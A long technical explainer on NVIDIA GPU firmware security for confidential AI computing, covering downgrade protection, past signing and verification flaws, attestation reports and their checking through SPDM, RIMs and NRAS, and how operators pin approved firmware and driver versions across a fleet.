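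NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has the most specific statement on firmware downgrades. Once a Hopper server in a confidential computing mode has firmware 1.8.0 or later, NVIDIA doesn't support a return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Version 1.7.1 is also the last Hopper release with the debug-access flaw CVE-2025-23301, which suggests that NVIDIA raised the minimum version because of that flaw. But "not supported" could mean either that the hardware refuses the old firmware or only that NVIDIA won't help a customer who installs it.

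Even if the hardware does refuse, the protection starts only with the upgrade. A server that has never had version 1.8.0, such as a new one that spent months in a warehouse, will still boot 1.7.1.

Operators often go back to an older driver when a new one causes trouble, which also brings back the older GSP firmware. None of these documents gives a minimum version for GSP images, so operators shouldn't assume that the FSP will reject an old one.

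Another remedy is to block known bad files individually. *BrokenTrust*, a 2026 slide deck from the security company Binarly, describes CVE-2025-3052, a flaw in a start-up module that carried a valid Microsoft signature. An attacker could use the module to bypass secure boot on any computer that trusted Microsoft's certificate for third-party code. Microsoft responded by adding 14 hashes to the list of programs that secure boot must reject. Such a list can block one program without affecting others that carry the same signature, but it protects only the computers that receive the updated list.

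### When signing has failed

The signing key is the most obvious target. In early 2022 the LAPSUS$ group stole about a terabyte of data from NVIDIA, including source code for GPU drivers and firmware, as TechPowerUp reported. The group also leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates with their private keys, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them under a rule meant to keep old drivers working. Administrators could block such drivers with a Windows policy.

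Those certificates were for signing Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the keys for signing GPU firmware. A leak of the firmware keys would be much harder to repair. GPUs would accept the thief's firmware as NVIDIA's own, and NVIDIA could withdraw the key only if it had designed the chip so that the key could be replaced.

A flaw in the code that checks signatures can let an attacker install altered firmware without stealing the signing key. NVIDIA's security researchers found such a flaw in the BMC firmware of Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers. Someone with administrator access to the BMC could install an altered image that still passed the signature check (CVE-2024-10237). The firmware image contained its own map of the regions that the signature covered, and the checking code relied on that map too much.

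Supermicro released a fix in January 2025 that added restrictions on the map. Binarly's researchers then found a way around them, tracked as CVE-2025-7937, so operators who had installed the first fix were still exposed. Supermicro issued another update that September. Designers shouldn't let an unverified file determine which of its own parts get checked.

The third type of failure is a flaw in validly signed code. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported on a free program that unlocks the CMP 170HX, an old NVIDIA card for mining cryptocurrency. The card contains the same Ampere chip as the A100, an AI accelerator, but NVIDIA limited its computing speed and locked most of its memory. The program raised the usable memory from 8 GB to 64 GB on one version and from 10 GB to 40 GB on the other. The cards cost about $250 at the time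 and memory was in short supply, so buyers had a strong motive to unlock them.

Krohn (2026) explained the flaw behind such an unlock in *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk at a hacker conference in Darmstadt that September. The team restored the card's full computing speed of 200 trillion operations per second and its 64 GB of memory. They exploited a memory-handling error in Booter, the heavy-secure program that starts the GSP on Ampere, without forging a signature or stealing a signing key. The chip correctly verified NVIDIA's signature on Booter and ran the program, and the error then let the team run their own instructions.

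NVIDIA had encrypted Booter, which made the error harder to find. But it also shipped a test version of the code encrypted with a key that the team could guess, and they found the error by reading that version.

The demonstration has limits. The people who unlocked the cards owned them and controlled the computers they were in. Hopper and Blackwell don't use Booter, so the same flaw can't affect their start-up. Ampere predates NVIDIA's confidential computing for GPUs, and no customer was relying on an attestation report from such a card. On Ampere servers still in use, though, an intruder with administrator rights might be able to run code in the chip's most trusted mode. A corrected Booter would help only if the chip also rejected the old one.

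Krohn's team concluded that the card's limits were in its VBIOS and not in its fuses, which seems to be true of most of the limits. In November, *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) described a hardware attack on the same chip that changed the fuses themselves. The attack gave one card up to 80 GB of memory and restored features that software alone had not. The card then ran one test about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100, because NVIDIA also disables some working parts of the retail A100.

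The attack requires physical access to the card, and Kate told NVIDIA about it before publishing. It matters for firmware security because burning some of this chip's fuses removes restrictions. A cautious designer makes each fuse add a restriction, since nobody can restore a burned one, but on this chip that permanence no longer helps the defender. Kate's work doesn't establish whether Hopper and Blackwell have the same weakness.

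### The owner's objection

The unlocked mining cards also show that signature checks can serve purposes other than security. NVIDIA used its control of the firmware to sell one chip as several products, and the checks stopped owners from using memory already on their cards.

Developers of open-source drivers have made a related objection for years. Nouveau, the community's Linux driver for NVIDIA cards, was written without the company's help. From the GeForce 900 series on, important functions needed firmware signed by NVIDIA. For a long time NVIDIA didn't supply the firmware Nouveau needed to raise a card's clock speed, so cards ran far below their normal performance. The developers couldn't write a replacement because the chip would have rejected it.

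The practical problem has eased because newer open drivers load NVIDIA's signed GSP firmware, which manages clock speeds itself. NVIDIA engineers such as John Hubbard also now contribute code to Nova, a new driver in the Linux kernel. Outside developers still can't inspect or change the firmware, so they can't fix it for an old card if NVIDIA stops doing so.

The usual argument against letting owners sign their own firmware is that a chip can't distinguish an owner's firmware from a thief's. In a rented server, even the real owner's firmware is a risk, because the cloud provider owns the GPU and confidential computing exists to protect customers from that provider. If the GPU ran any firmware its owner had signed, the provider could use it to get the customer's data.

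This is a good argument for checking signatures, but it doesn't show that NVIDIA's key has to be the only one. On PCs, secure boot often lets owners add their own keys. A GPU could do the same and include in its attestation report whose firmware it was running, so that customers could refuse any they didn't trust. The security drawback of supporting a second key is that it would add complexity to the most sensitive code on the chip. NVIDIA would also lose a means of separating its products, which is a commercial drawback.

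### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could factor *n* and recover NVIDIA's private key from the public one. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine, but accelerators can stay in service for years and the code in a boot ROM can't be changed, so chip designers have to choose a signature algorithm long before the threat arrives. For this reason, the US National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 guidance lists firmware signing among the first uses to convert to post-quantum signatures, and calls for using them exclusively by 2030 in national security systems.

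Some links of the chain may be easier to change than others on GPUs already in service. If the boot ROM's check of the FSP's firmware accepts only RSA, no update can add another signature algorithm.

The next link, the FSP's check of the first GSP image, looks more flexible. NVIDIA's forum advises updating the VBIOS to fix unrecognized commands, which implies that some of the FSP's message-handling code can change. Hopper uses version 1 of the message format and Blackwell uses version 2 (Hubbard, 2026, *Select FSP Chain of Trust version*). The signature size also differs between them (Hubbard, 2025, *Add FSP Chain of Trust boot*).

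The present format couldn't carry the new signatures, however. ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum signature standard, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes and public keys of at least 1,312 bytes, and the message allows 384 bytes for each. NVIDIA would need a new format, new FSP firmware and a matching driver. Even then, someone who could forge RSA signatures could replace the FSP's firmware with a version that skipped the new check. The boot ROM would accept that version, so a complete change probably requires new silicon. On boards that have one, an external security chip that used a post-quantum algorithm could block the replacement, because it controls the flash.

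The timetable became less certain on December 5, 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the companies' unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. No algorithms are named, so it is unclear from the statement whether NVIDIA's signatures are affected. The Financial Times, as relayed by Bloomingbit (December 2026), reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, which uses shorter keys than NVIDIA's RSA-3K. The companies say the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and both plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027.

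## What does a GPU attestation report say, and how is it checked?

A GPU attestation report is a signed list of hashes that describes the firmware and settings of one GPU. Secure boot should already have stopped the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA didn't sign. The report lets someone outside the machine find out which signed firmware is running and whether the settings are as expected. A verifier checks the signature on the report, then compares the hashes with values that NVIDIA publishes.

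### The identity key and the attestation key

Every H100 has a unique private identity key, which NVIDIA burns into fuses during manufacture, according to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and says it destroys all copies of the private key. Customers have to trust NVIDIA on this, which matters because anyone with a copy could impersonate the GPU. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the public key so that a verifier can recognize the chip as a real NVIDIA GPU.

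The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it regenerates at every full reset. The same inputs always produce the same key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes the inputs as measurements the GPU takes while it loads the GSP's first image and reads certain security fuses. The calculation must also include a secret from the chip, because otherwise anyone who knew the firmware hashes, which aren't secret, could work out the key. The GPU then uses its identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

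This design resembles the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group. A DICE device has a unique secret that only its first, unchangeable code can read. At each start, that code measures the next piece of code and computes

*new secret* = HMAC(*device secret*, *hash of the next code*)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, so nobody can compute the result without the device secret. The first code then locks the device secret until the next reset and passes only the new secret to later code, which derives its keys from it. If the measured code changes, all of those keys change too.

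This prevents an intruder's altered firmware from signing reports with the genuine firmware's key. It also helps if a flaw in old firmware leaks its key, because updating the firmware gives the GPU a new key that the attacker can't calculate. The old key can still sign forged reports, but its certificate identifies the old firmware, so a verifier can reject them.

NVIDIA's design differs from DICE at least in that NVIDIA burns the identity key itself into the chip, whereas a DICE device normally derives that key from the device secret. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published the exact calculation for the attestation key, so outsiders can't be sure which firmware changes alter it. If the calculation uses only the GSP's first image and the fuses, changing the VBIOS or the GSP's main program wouldn't change the key and would show up only in the measurements.

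No firmware update can help if the identity key itself leaks. NVIDIA would have to revoke that GPU's certificate.

### The SPDM exchange

The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets a device prove its identity, report measurements and agree encryption keys. On an H100, the driver makes the requests and software on the GSP answers them. A full exchange has five parts:

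1. The driver asks which versions and features of SPDM the GPU supports, and the two settle on algorithms.
2. The driver asks for a hash of the GPU's certificate chain and then for the chain itself. It can skip the second request if it already has a chain with that hash.
3. The verifier generates a nonce, and the driver passes it to the GPU in a request for measurements.
4. The GPU returns its measurements with a signature that covers both the response and the request, including the nonce.
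5. The driver and the GPU agree secret keys for their later traffic.

NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices accept. The commands use SHA-384 hashes and 384-bit elliptic-curve signatures. They cover the first four parts but not the fifth, so a device can use them to report its state but not to set up an encrypted session.

GPUs in CC mode do need the fifth part, because everything they exchange with the CVM crosses memory and wiring that the host controls. The driver and the GPU use a method called Diffie–Hellman. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a* mod *p*, and the GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g*^*b* mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, mod *p*, and both get *g*^(*ab*) mod *p*. A host administrator who sees both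 messages has no practical way to calculate that value. SPDM also requires the GPU to sign its part, which prevents the host from posing as the GPU and running a separate exchange with each side.

Gu and colleagues found that the driver and an H100 derive 44 keys from this shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP, six protect traffic with SEC2, and 32 protect the engines that copy data in and out of the GPU.

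The key exchange also happens earlier than the list suggests. The driver completes it while loading, before the GSP's main program starts, and the verifier requests measurements afterwards. If the driver unloads, the keys are lost, and the GPU will not start a new session until a reset wipes its memory. Nertney therefore tells developers to keep the driver loaded even when nothing is using it.

### What the report contains

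The attestation report is the GPU's response to the measurement request, in the SPDM 1.1 format, according to NVIDIA's introduction to its checking tool. It has three main parts.

The first part has 64 measurement records, each containing a code for the type of measurement, a size and a hash. If the hashes are SHA-384 values, like those in the GPU's boot checks, they take up 3,072 bytes in total.

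SPDM's "opaque block" follows the records. The standard leaves the block's format to the manufacturer, and NVIDIA uses it to identify the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier needs to choose the expected values.

The GPU's signature comes last and prevents the host from changing a hash or a version number while carrying the report to the verifier.

The records cover only some of the GPU's firmware, fuses and registers. Measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, and nobody could publish expected values for memory whose contents change with each workload. Some records contain events or settings that have no single correct value.

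Despite their name, the "driver" measurements describe the GSP firmware that comes with NVIDIA's driver. In a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified version of the kernel driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly.

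This is a serious limitation because the driver holds the session keys, and an altered driver could leak both the keys and the customer's data. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* advises customers to turn on secure boot in the CVM so that it loads only GPU drivers signed by the operating system's distributor. Only the CPU's own attestation lets a remote party confirm that secure boot is on.

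### Checking the certificates

The verifier starts with the GPU's chain of five certificates:

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signed this report | The GPU |
| Device identity | This particular GPU | The GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's key for certifying individual GPUs | The driver |
| Model | The provisioner's key | The driver |
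| Root | The whole chain | The verifier's own copy |

The verifier checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it.

A valid chain may still contain a certificate that NVIDIA has revoked, perhaps because a key leaked. The verifier therefore asks NVIDIA for the status of each certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check for revocation. NVIDIA answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". It signs each answer and includes a nonce from the request so that an attacker can't replay a "good" answer from before the revocation.

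Revocation matters more for GPUs than for many other certificate holders. Intel (2026) published a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the GPU certificate chain expires on December 31, 9999. NVIDIA therefore has to revoke a compromised GPU's certificate rather than wait for it to expire, and a verifier that skips the revocation check would keep accepting that GPU indefinitely.

After the certificate chain passes validation, the verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the report's signature. It also confirms that the report contains the expected nonce and that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report.

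### Comparing the measurements

The expected hashes come in a Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), a signed file that lists the measurements for one version of a driver or VBIOS. NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS images separately, so the verifier needs two RIMs for each GPU.

The IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page, describes a public web service that lists every available RIM by name and delivers the files on request. For example, NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 is the RIM for version 535.104.05 of the Hopper GPU driver. If NVIDIA has no RIM for the version a GPU is running, the GPU fails attestation.

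The verifier must also check each RIM, because an attacker who could substitute a false one could make any firmware look correct. It checks the file's format and version, validates its certificate chain against another root certificate that it already holds, confirms with NVIDIA that no certificate in the chain has been revoked, and verifies the file's signature. It also checks that the driver and VBIOS RIMs don't both give values for the same record.

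The certificates for RIMs expire, unlike the GPU's certificate. In Intel's sample, the VBIOS RIM's certificate chain expires in October 2027 and the driver RIM's in December 2027. An unchanged server could therefore start to fail attestation unless NVIDIA re-signs its RIMs with newer certificates.

NVIDIA also uses revocation to mark pre-release drivers by placing their RIM certificates on "hold". Its online verifier used to accept these drivers. Since December 2024 it has rejected them unless the customer explicitly asks for them, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*.

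The verifier compares the hashes only after these steps. For every record that has reference values, the reported hash must match one of the values that the RIMs allow for that record. The comparison fails if even one record among dozens doesn't match.

### A valid signature on a bad measurement

Suppose a verifier has checked both certificate roots, every revocation status, the nonce and all the signatures, and found no problem. It now compares four records, shown here with invented hashes of four characters:

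| Record | Source of the reference value | Allowed | Reported | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | VBIOS RIM | 3fa1 | 3fa1 | Yes |
| 12 | Driver RIM | 88c0 | 88c0 | Yes |
| 20 | Driver RIM | b7d2 or 41e9 | 41e9 | Yes |
| 31 | VBIOS RIM | 6a05 | e91c | No |

The GPU fails the check because of record 31. The valid signatures show that a real NVIDIA GPU recorded e91c and that nobody changed the value afterwards. If the host had replaced e91c with 6a05 to hide the problem, the signature on the report would not have matched.

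The verifier can't tell from e91c what is different. The GPU might have an unusual setting, or its VBIOS might differ from NVIDIA's published release with the same version number. NVIDIA's reference value could also be wrong, or the GPU could be taking the measurement incorrectly.

A mismatch may well have a harmless cause. Google Cloud warns customers that GPU attestation may fail with a mismatch in record 9, and says it is working with NVIDIA on a fix. Fully stopping and restarting the CVM works around the problem, but rebooting from inside it doesn't. Operators still have to treat a mismatch as a failure until they know the cause, and they should save the report before restarting, since the restart may remove the only evidence.

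Mismatches are easier to diagnose with version 1.0 of the results from NVIDIA's online verifier than with version 3.0. Version 1.0 identifies the mismatched records and gives the expected and reported values. The list of version 3.0 results in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes neither.

### The local verifier and NRAS

The customer can run these checks with NVIDIA's local verifier, a program that normally runs inside the CVM, or send the evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), an online verifier that NVIDIA launched in July 2023. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the local verifier makes the comparison on the customer's side but still contacts NVIDIA for the RIMs and the revocation checks.

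| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the hashes | The customer's software | NVIDIA's servers |
| What the customer sends to NVIDIA | Requests for two RIMs and for the status of certificates | The whole report, the GPU's certificates and the nonce |
| What the customer gets back | RIMs and revocation answers | A verdict with NVIDIA's signature |
| What NVIDIA has to get right | The chip, its firmware, the certificates, the RIMs and the revocation answers | All of these, and the comparison and the security of the key that signs the verdict |

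Both options give NVIDIA some information about the customer. NVIDIA says NRAS collects IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and promises to delete this data once it no longer needs it to run, secure and troubleshoot the service. The local verifier gives NVIDIA less, but its RIM requests still reveal the driver and VBIOS versions. Its revocation checks also have to identify the certificates being checked, which would probably let NVIDIA recognize the GPU.

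NRAS returns its result as a token, a short signed message that the customer can show to others. According to Nertney, in 2023 the service signed tokens with keys whose certificates lasted only 24 hours, which limited the damage if a key leaked. Each token had an expiry time. NRAS also stored every nonce for 24 hours and rejected repeats for the same GPU. But each NRAS server kept its own record, so a repeated request might succeed on a different server. The relying party should therefore check that the token contains the nonce from its own request.

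NVIDIA calls the statements in a token "claims". These are the main ones in version 3.0:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x-nvidia-overall-att-result | Whether the attestation as a whole succeeded |
| measres | Whether the measurements matched the RIMs |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match | Whether the report contains the nonce from the request |
| x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | Whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report |
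| x-nvidia-cert-status | Whether a certificate chain is valid, invalid, expired or revoked |
| x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status | NVIDIA's answer to the revocation check |
| secboot | Whether secure boot is on |
| dbgstat | Whether the GPU's debugging facilities are on |
| x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version and x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version | The versions in use |

One request can cover several GPUs. The main token then contains the overall result and a hash of each GPU's detailed claims, so nobody can swap one GPU's claims for another's without detection.

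NVIDIA doesn't specify exactly which claims must hold for the overall result to be true, so a cautious relying party would also check that secure boot is on and debugging is off. The documentation may also be out of date. According to NVIDIA's list, one claim confirms that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation, but that claim is true for the Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample.

### What a pass proves

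If the GPU's keys are still secret and the verifier works correctly, a pass has these implications:

- It proves that a real NVIDIA GPU signed the report, and that NVIDIA had not revoked its certificate when the verifier asked.
- It proves that the GPU signed the report after receiving the verifier's nonce.
- It proves that the measurements match NVIDIA's published values for the driver and VBIOS versions in the report.
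- It doesn't prove that those versions are free of known flaws. The operator has to decide separately which versions to accept.
- It doesn't prove that the kernel driver is genuine.
- It doesn't prove anything about the CPU, the BMC, the network cards or the model's weights.
- It doesn't prove that the GPU will stay in the same state, or that a particular workload is running on it.
- It doesn't prove that NVIDIA's firmware is honest or well written.

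NVIDIA has replaced its original Python tools with a toolkit that can also attest GPUs outside CC mode, and the version 3.0 claims do not include the mode. A relying party that needs CC mode should therefore confirm it explicitly rather than infer it from a successful result.

### Relying on NVIDIA

When NRAS checks a report, NVIDIA fills every role, from making the chip to deciding whether the report passes. Harmful firmware would pass every check if NVIDIA released it with a matching RIM, whether by mistake, under a government's orders or because an intruder controlled its signing systems.

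NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* nevertheless describes NRAS as the most secure option and simple to operate. NVIDIA also notes that NRAS runs in a protected, attested environment, issues tokens in a standard format and saves customers from running their own verifier. The company discourages running the local verifier as a standalone program in production and recommends using it through its attestation toolkit instead.

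A local verifier runs inside the CVM whose GPU it checks, so an intruder in the CVM could alter it to report success. A company about to send a decryption key to that CVM therefore has little reason to trust the local result. It needs a result from a remote verifier that the intruder doesn't control, and NRAS provides one as a signed token.

But this argument supports checking the evidence on another machine, which doesn't have to be NVIDIA's. The GPU's signature protects the report wherever it is sent. Google Cloud offers a separate tool that can save the evidence to a file and verify it later, so a customer could collect it in the CVM and check it on a trusted machine elsewhere. NRAS's protected environment should also reassure only customers who can check its attestation and know what code runs inside.

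Using NRAS requires little extra trust in NVIDIA's honesty, because NVIDIA could already deceive a customer through the chip, the firmware or the RIMs. The added risk comes mostly from mistakes and intruders. Someone who stole a key for signing NRAS tokens could forge verdicts without touching a GPU. NRAS also has bugs, like other software, and NVIDIA's release notes for January and April 2025 mention fixes for security vulnerabilities in three versions.

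NRAS may also apply a policy that the customer doesn't see. According to Nertney, the service can still return a good result when some measurements don't match but NVIDIA knows why. This could spare customers false alarms like the one in record 9, but customers who want a strict comparison would need to check the claim about measurements or compare the hashes themselves.

An attestation result issued by another company may still depend on NVIDIA's check of the GPU. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, can check a CVM and its GPUs in one request. Intel verifies the CPU's evidence itself but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS, then places NVIDIA's token inside its own. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can also use a local GPU verifier, which removes the need for NRAS to check the evidence but still relies on NVIDIA for RIMs and revocation data.

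For customers who can't connect to NVIDIA at all, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that runs on the customer's premises and keeps copies of the RIMs and revocation data. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Like any offline check, Trust Outpost may miss a recent revocation if its copies are out of date.

None of these arrangements gives the customer an independent source of expected measurements. The developer who asked about the driver measurements on NVIDIA's forum also asked how to reproduce them without querying a GPU, and the reply didn't give a method. Even if someone could reproduce the hashes from NVIDIA's firmware files, this would show only that the RIM matched the files. To learn whether the firmware was safe, they would have to examine the code, most of which is closed source.

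The public list of RIMs allows a modest check on NVIDIA. Nertney says the company doesn't change a RIM after publishing it, so outsiders could save copies and look for changes or unexplained additions. They couldn't detect a false RIM that NVIDIA served to only one customer unless that customer compared it with others' saved copies.

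## How are a fleet's firmware and driver versions pinned?

Operators pin versions by keeping their own list of approved firmware and drivers and assigning work only to GPUs that report versions on it. They need this list because NVIDIA's signatures and published measurements cover old releases as well as new ones.

NVIDIA generates a reference integrity measurement (RIM) with each driver and VBIOS build, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its RIM service. A later security fix doesn't automatically remove the earlier RIM. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* uses the RIM for driver 535.104.05 as its download example, although NVIDIA has since released the 550, 570, 580 and 595 branches. NVIDIA can revoke a RIM's certificate, but an operator who waits for that lets NVIDIA decide when a version is too old.

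### Writing the list

NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* explains how operators can add their own rules to the company's attestation toolkit. The operator writes a policy in Rego, a language for testing structured data. The toolkit checks the evidence from each device, turns the results into claims and passes them to the policy. Attestation fails unless a rule called `nv_match` is true.

NVIDIA's sample policy doesn't test versions. It also includes the claim `measres`, the result of comparing the measurements, without requiring its value to be "success". In Rego, a claim on its own counts as true unless it is missing or false, so the value "fail" would satisfy that line too. The toolkit may catch a mismatch at another step, but operators shouldn't rely on that in their own policies.

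The following policy accepts two pairs of VBIOS and driver on a server with eight Hopper GPUs:

```
package policy
import future.keywords.every
import future.keywords.in

approved := {
  ["96.00.CF.00.02", "570.172.08"],
  ["96.00.D9.00.01", "580.65.06"]
}

default nv_match := false
nv_match {
  count(input) == 8
  every gpu in input {
    gpu["x-nvidia-device-type"] == "gpu"
    gpu.measres == "success"
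    gpu.secboot == true
    [gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version"],
     gpu["x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version"]] in approved
  }
}
```

The final "01" in the second VBIOS number is a placeholder. NVIDIA's requirements list those digits as "XX", so an operator has to read the full number from its own GPUs. The count check is needed because Rego's "every" is true for an empty list, so a server that returned no GPU claims would otherwise pass.

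The policy lists pairs of VBIOS and driver versions because a separate list for each would accept four combinations when the operator had tested only two. Intel's *Policy Builder* simplifies writing such rules for Intel's attestation service by turning a file of claims and allowed values into equality tests. An operator using it should check that the finished policy still ties each driver to its VBIOS.

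A rule also fails if it tests a claim that the toolkit doesn't supply. For example, NVIDIA's list of version 3.0 claims includes one for the GPU's debugging facilities, but the sample output in its configuration guide omits it. Operators should therefore try a policy on real output first and record which version of the claims it expects. According to NVIDIA's *SDK Compatibility*, releases of the older Python toolkit from 2.4.0 on can produce either version 2.0 or 3.0 claims.

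### Versions that have to move together

A driver update also brings new GSP firmware, and the new driver may need a newer VBIOS, host kernel or verifier. NVIDIA (2025) sets these requirements for confidential computing with driver 580.65.06, in release notes from August 2025:

| GPU and mode | VBIOS | Kernel | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, one GPU per CVM | 96.00.D9.00.XX (firmware package 1.8.0) | Intel: 6.12, vendor's version; AMD: 6.11 or later | 2.5.0 or later |
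| H20, one GPU per CVM | 96.00.D0.00.06 | Same | 2.5.0 or later |
| H800, one GPU per CVM | 96.00.5E.00.02 | Same | 2.5.0 or later |
| Eight Hopper GPUs in one CVM (Protected PCIe) | 96.00.D9.00.XX (firmware package 1.8.0) | Same | Protected PCIe verifier 1.5.0 or later |
| B200, one GPU per CVM | 97.00.C5.00.xx (firmware package 1.2.0) | Intel: 6.12, vendor's version; AMD: 6.11 | 2.6.0 or later |
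| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, one GPU per CVM | 98.02.81.00.01 | Intel: 6.12, vendor's version; AMD: 6.11 or later | 2.6.0 or later |

All six rows also require Ubuntu 24.04. Requirements like these change quickly. For Protected PCIe, NVIDIA earlier asked only for firmware 1.7.0 and a driver from the 570 branch. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers container-based deployments, now specifies Ubuntu 25.10 for the host. The verifiers in the table belong to the Python toolkit, which NVIDIA planned to stop supporting on September 15, 2026, so a new deployment should use its C++ replacement.

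The table lists versions that work together, but they may not be safe. Its B200 firmware, 1.2.0, is the newest Blackwell version listed as affected in the database entry for CVE-2025-23301, the debug-access flaw. NVIDIA disclosed that flaw a month after these notes, so an operator who installed the listed version and then stopped updating would have kept the flaw. In March 2026, Lenovo Press published a tested combination for one of its Hopper servers, with firmware 1.7.0, VBIOS 96.00.CF.00.02 and driver 570.172.08. That firmware is also in the affected range. Operators therefore have to read security bulletins as well as compatibility tables.

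The order of updates can matter too. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, the notes for an April 2026 driver, warns that the driver won't start certain Hopper GPUs whose VBIOS is older than 96.00.68.00.xx until the operator updates it. The H800's minimum in the table, 96.00.5E.00.02, is older than that (the numbers are hexadecimal), so an H800 of the affected hardware revision could meet the 2025 requirement and still fail to start after a driver update.

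Some servers also need software packages for the NVSwitch chips that connect their GPUs. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* requires these packages to come from the same branch as the driver.

Approving a whole set of versions at once therefore makes sense. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for this, with rows for the server model, CPU firmware, BIOS settings, GPU firmware and CC mode, and a named owner for each. The filled-in example describes a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Some of its entries are minimums, such as version "1.55+" of AMD's security firmware. To pin the set, an operator has to replace each minimum with the exact version it tested.

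### A security bulletin and 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator has 1,000 Hopper GPUs in 125 servers, all in Protected PCIe mode. The operator's list contains the two pairs in the policy above. The older pair, with firmware 1.7.0, runs on 600 GPUs in 75 servers, and the newer pair, with firmware 1.8.0, runs on the other 400. NVIDIA then publishes its bulletin on CVE-2025-23301, which affects Hopper firmware up to 1.7.1.

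The operator has already approved a pair that contains the fix, so it can start moving servers immediately. If the flaw had affected both pairs, it would first have had to test a third. A possible schedule is:

| Day | Servers to update | GPUs left on the older pair | Change to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 600 | No new installations of the older pair |
| 1–4 | 2, as a test group | 584 | None |
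| 5–8 | 8 | 520 | None |
| 9–19 | 65, at about six a day | 0 | None |
| 21 | Any that failed earlier | 0 | The older pair leaves the list |

For each server, the operator moves the work elsewhere, updates the VBIOS, cuts and restores the power, updates the driver and runs attestation. Between updates, the server has a new VBIOS and an old driver. That combination isn't on the list, so the server shouldn't receive work until both updates are complete. If the procedure takes three hours per server, the whole rollout uses up 1,800 GPU-hours, or 75 GPU-days.

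Removing the older pair too early could lose far more work. If the operator removed it on day 0, 600 GPUs would fail their next check. They would return to service at six servers a day, the last of them on the thirteenth day, and the fleet would lose about 4,000 GPU-days.

If the operator instead updated all 75 servers at once, a bad release would affect all of them. For example, according to NVIDIA's release notes, Hopper firmware 1.6.0 made a GPU or NVSwitch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus during a power cycle, which is a normal part of a firmware update. NVIDIA fixed the fault in 1.7.0.

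Even careful testing can miss a fault like this. If it occurs on one restart in 50, restarting each of the two test servers once has a 4% chance of revealing it. Ten restarts of each raise the chance to 33%, and ten restarts of each of the first ten servers raise it to 87%. Testing is especially important because NVIDIA doesn't support a return to 1.7.1 once a server has 1.8.0. If the new driver causes trouble, the operator can restore the old one, but would then have to test and approve it with the new VBIOS.

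Moving too slowly leaves all 600 GPUs open to a flaw that attackers can now read about. Three weeks seems reasonable for this flaw, because exploiting it requires local access and its severity score is moderate. It would be far too long for a BMC flaw that an attacker could exploit over the network without logging in. In that case, the operator should isolate the BMCs on the first day and update them afterwards.

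The fixed end date also prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent. Without one, the older pair might stay on the list for months because the last few servers are hard to update, and any other server running it would also pass verification. Customers who keep their own lists need to know the date, since a customer who drops the older pair on day 7 will reject servers that the operator doesn't plan to update until day 19.

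### Signed drivers and stored settings

Since the GPU doesn't measure the kernel driver, operators need the host's secure boot to keep out an altered one.

*How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads* (Strzelczyk and Eidelman, 2025) explains how to use GPU drivers with secure boot on Google Cloud. Linux distributions usually don't include GPU drivers, and secure boot blocks a driver that the operator installs by hand because it has no signature that the system trusts. The operator can create its own certificate, install and sign the driver on a machine with secure boot off, and save a disk image that trusts the certificate. Google's script automates these steps and takes up to 30 minutes. Machines started from that image can run with secure boot on, but the operator has to turn it on because it is off by default on Google's ordinary virtual machines.

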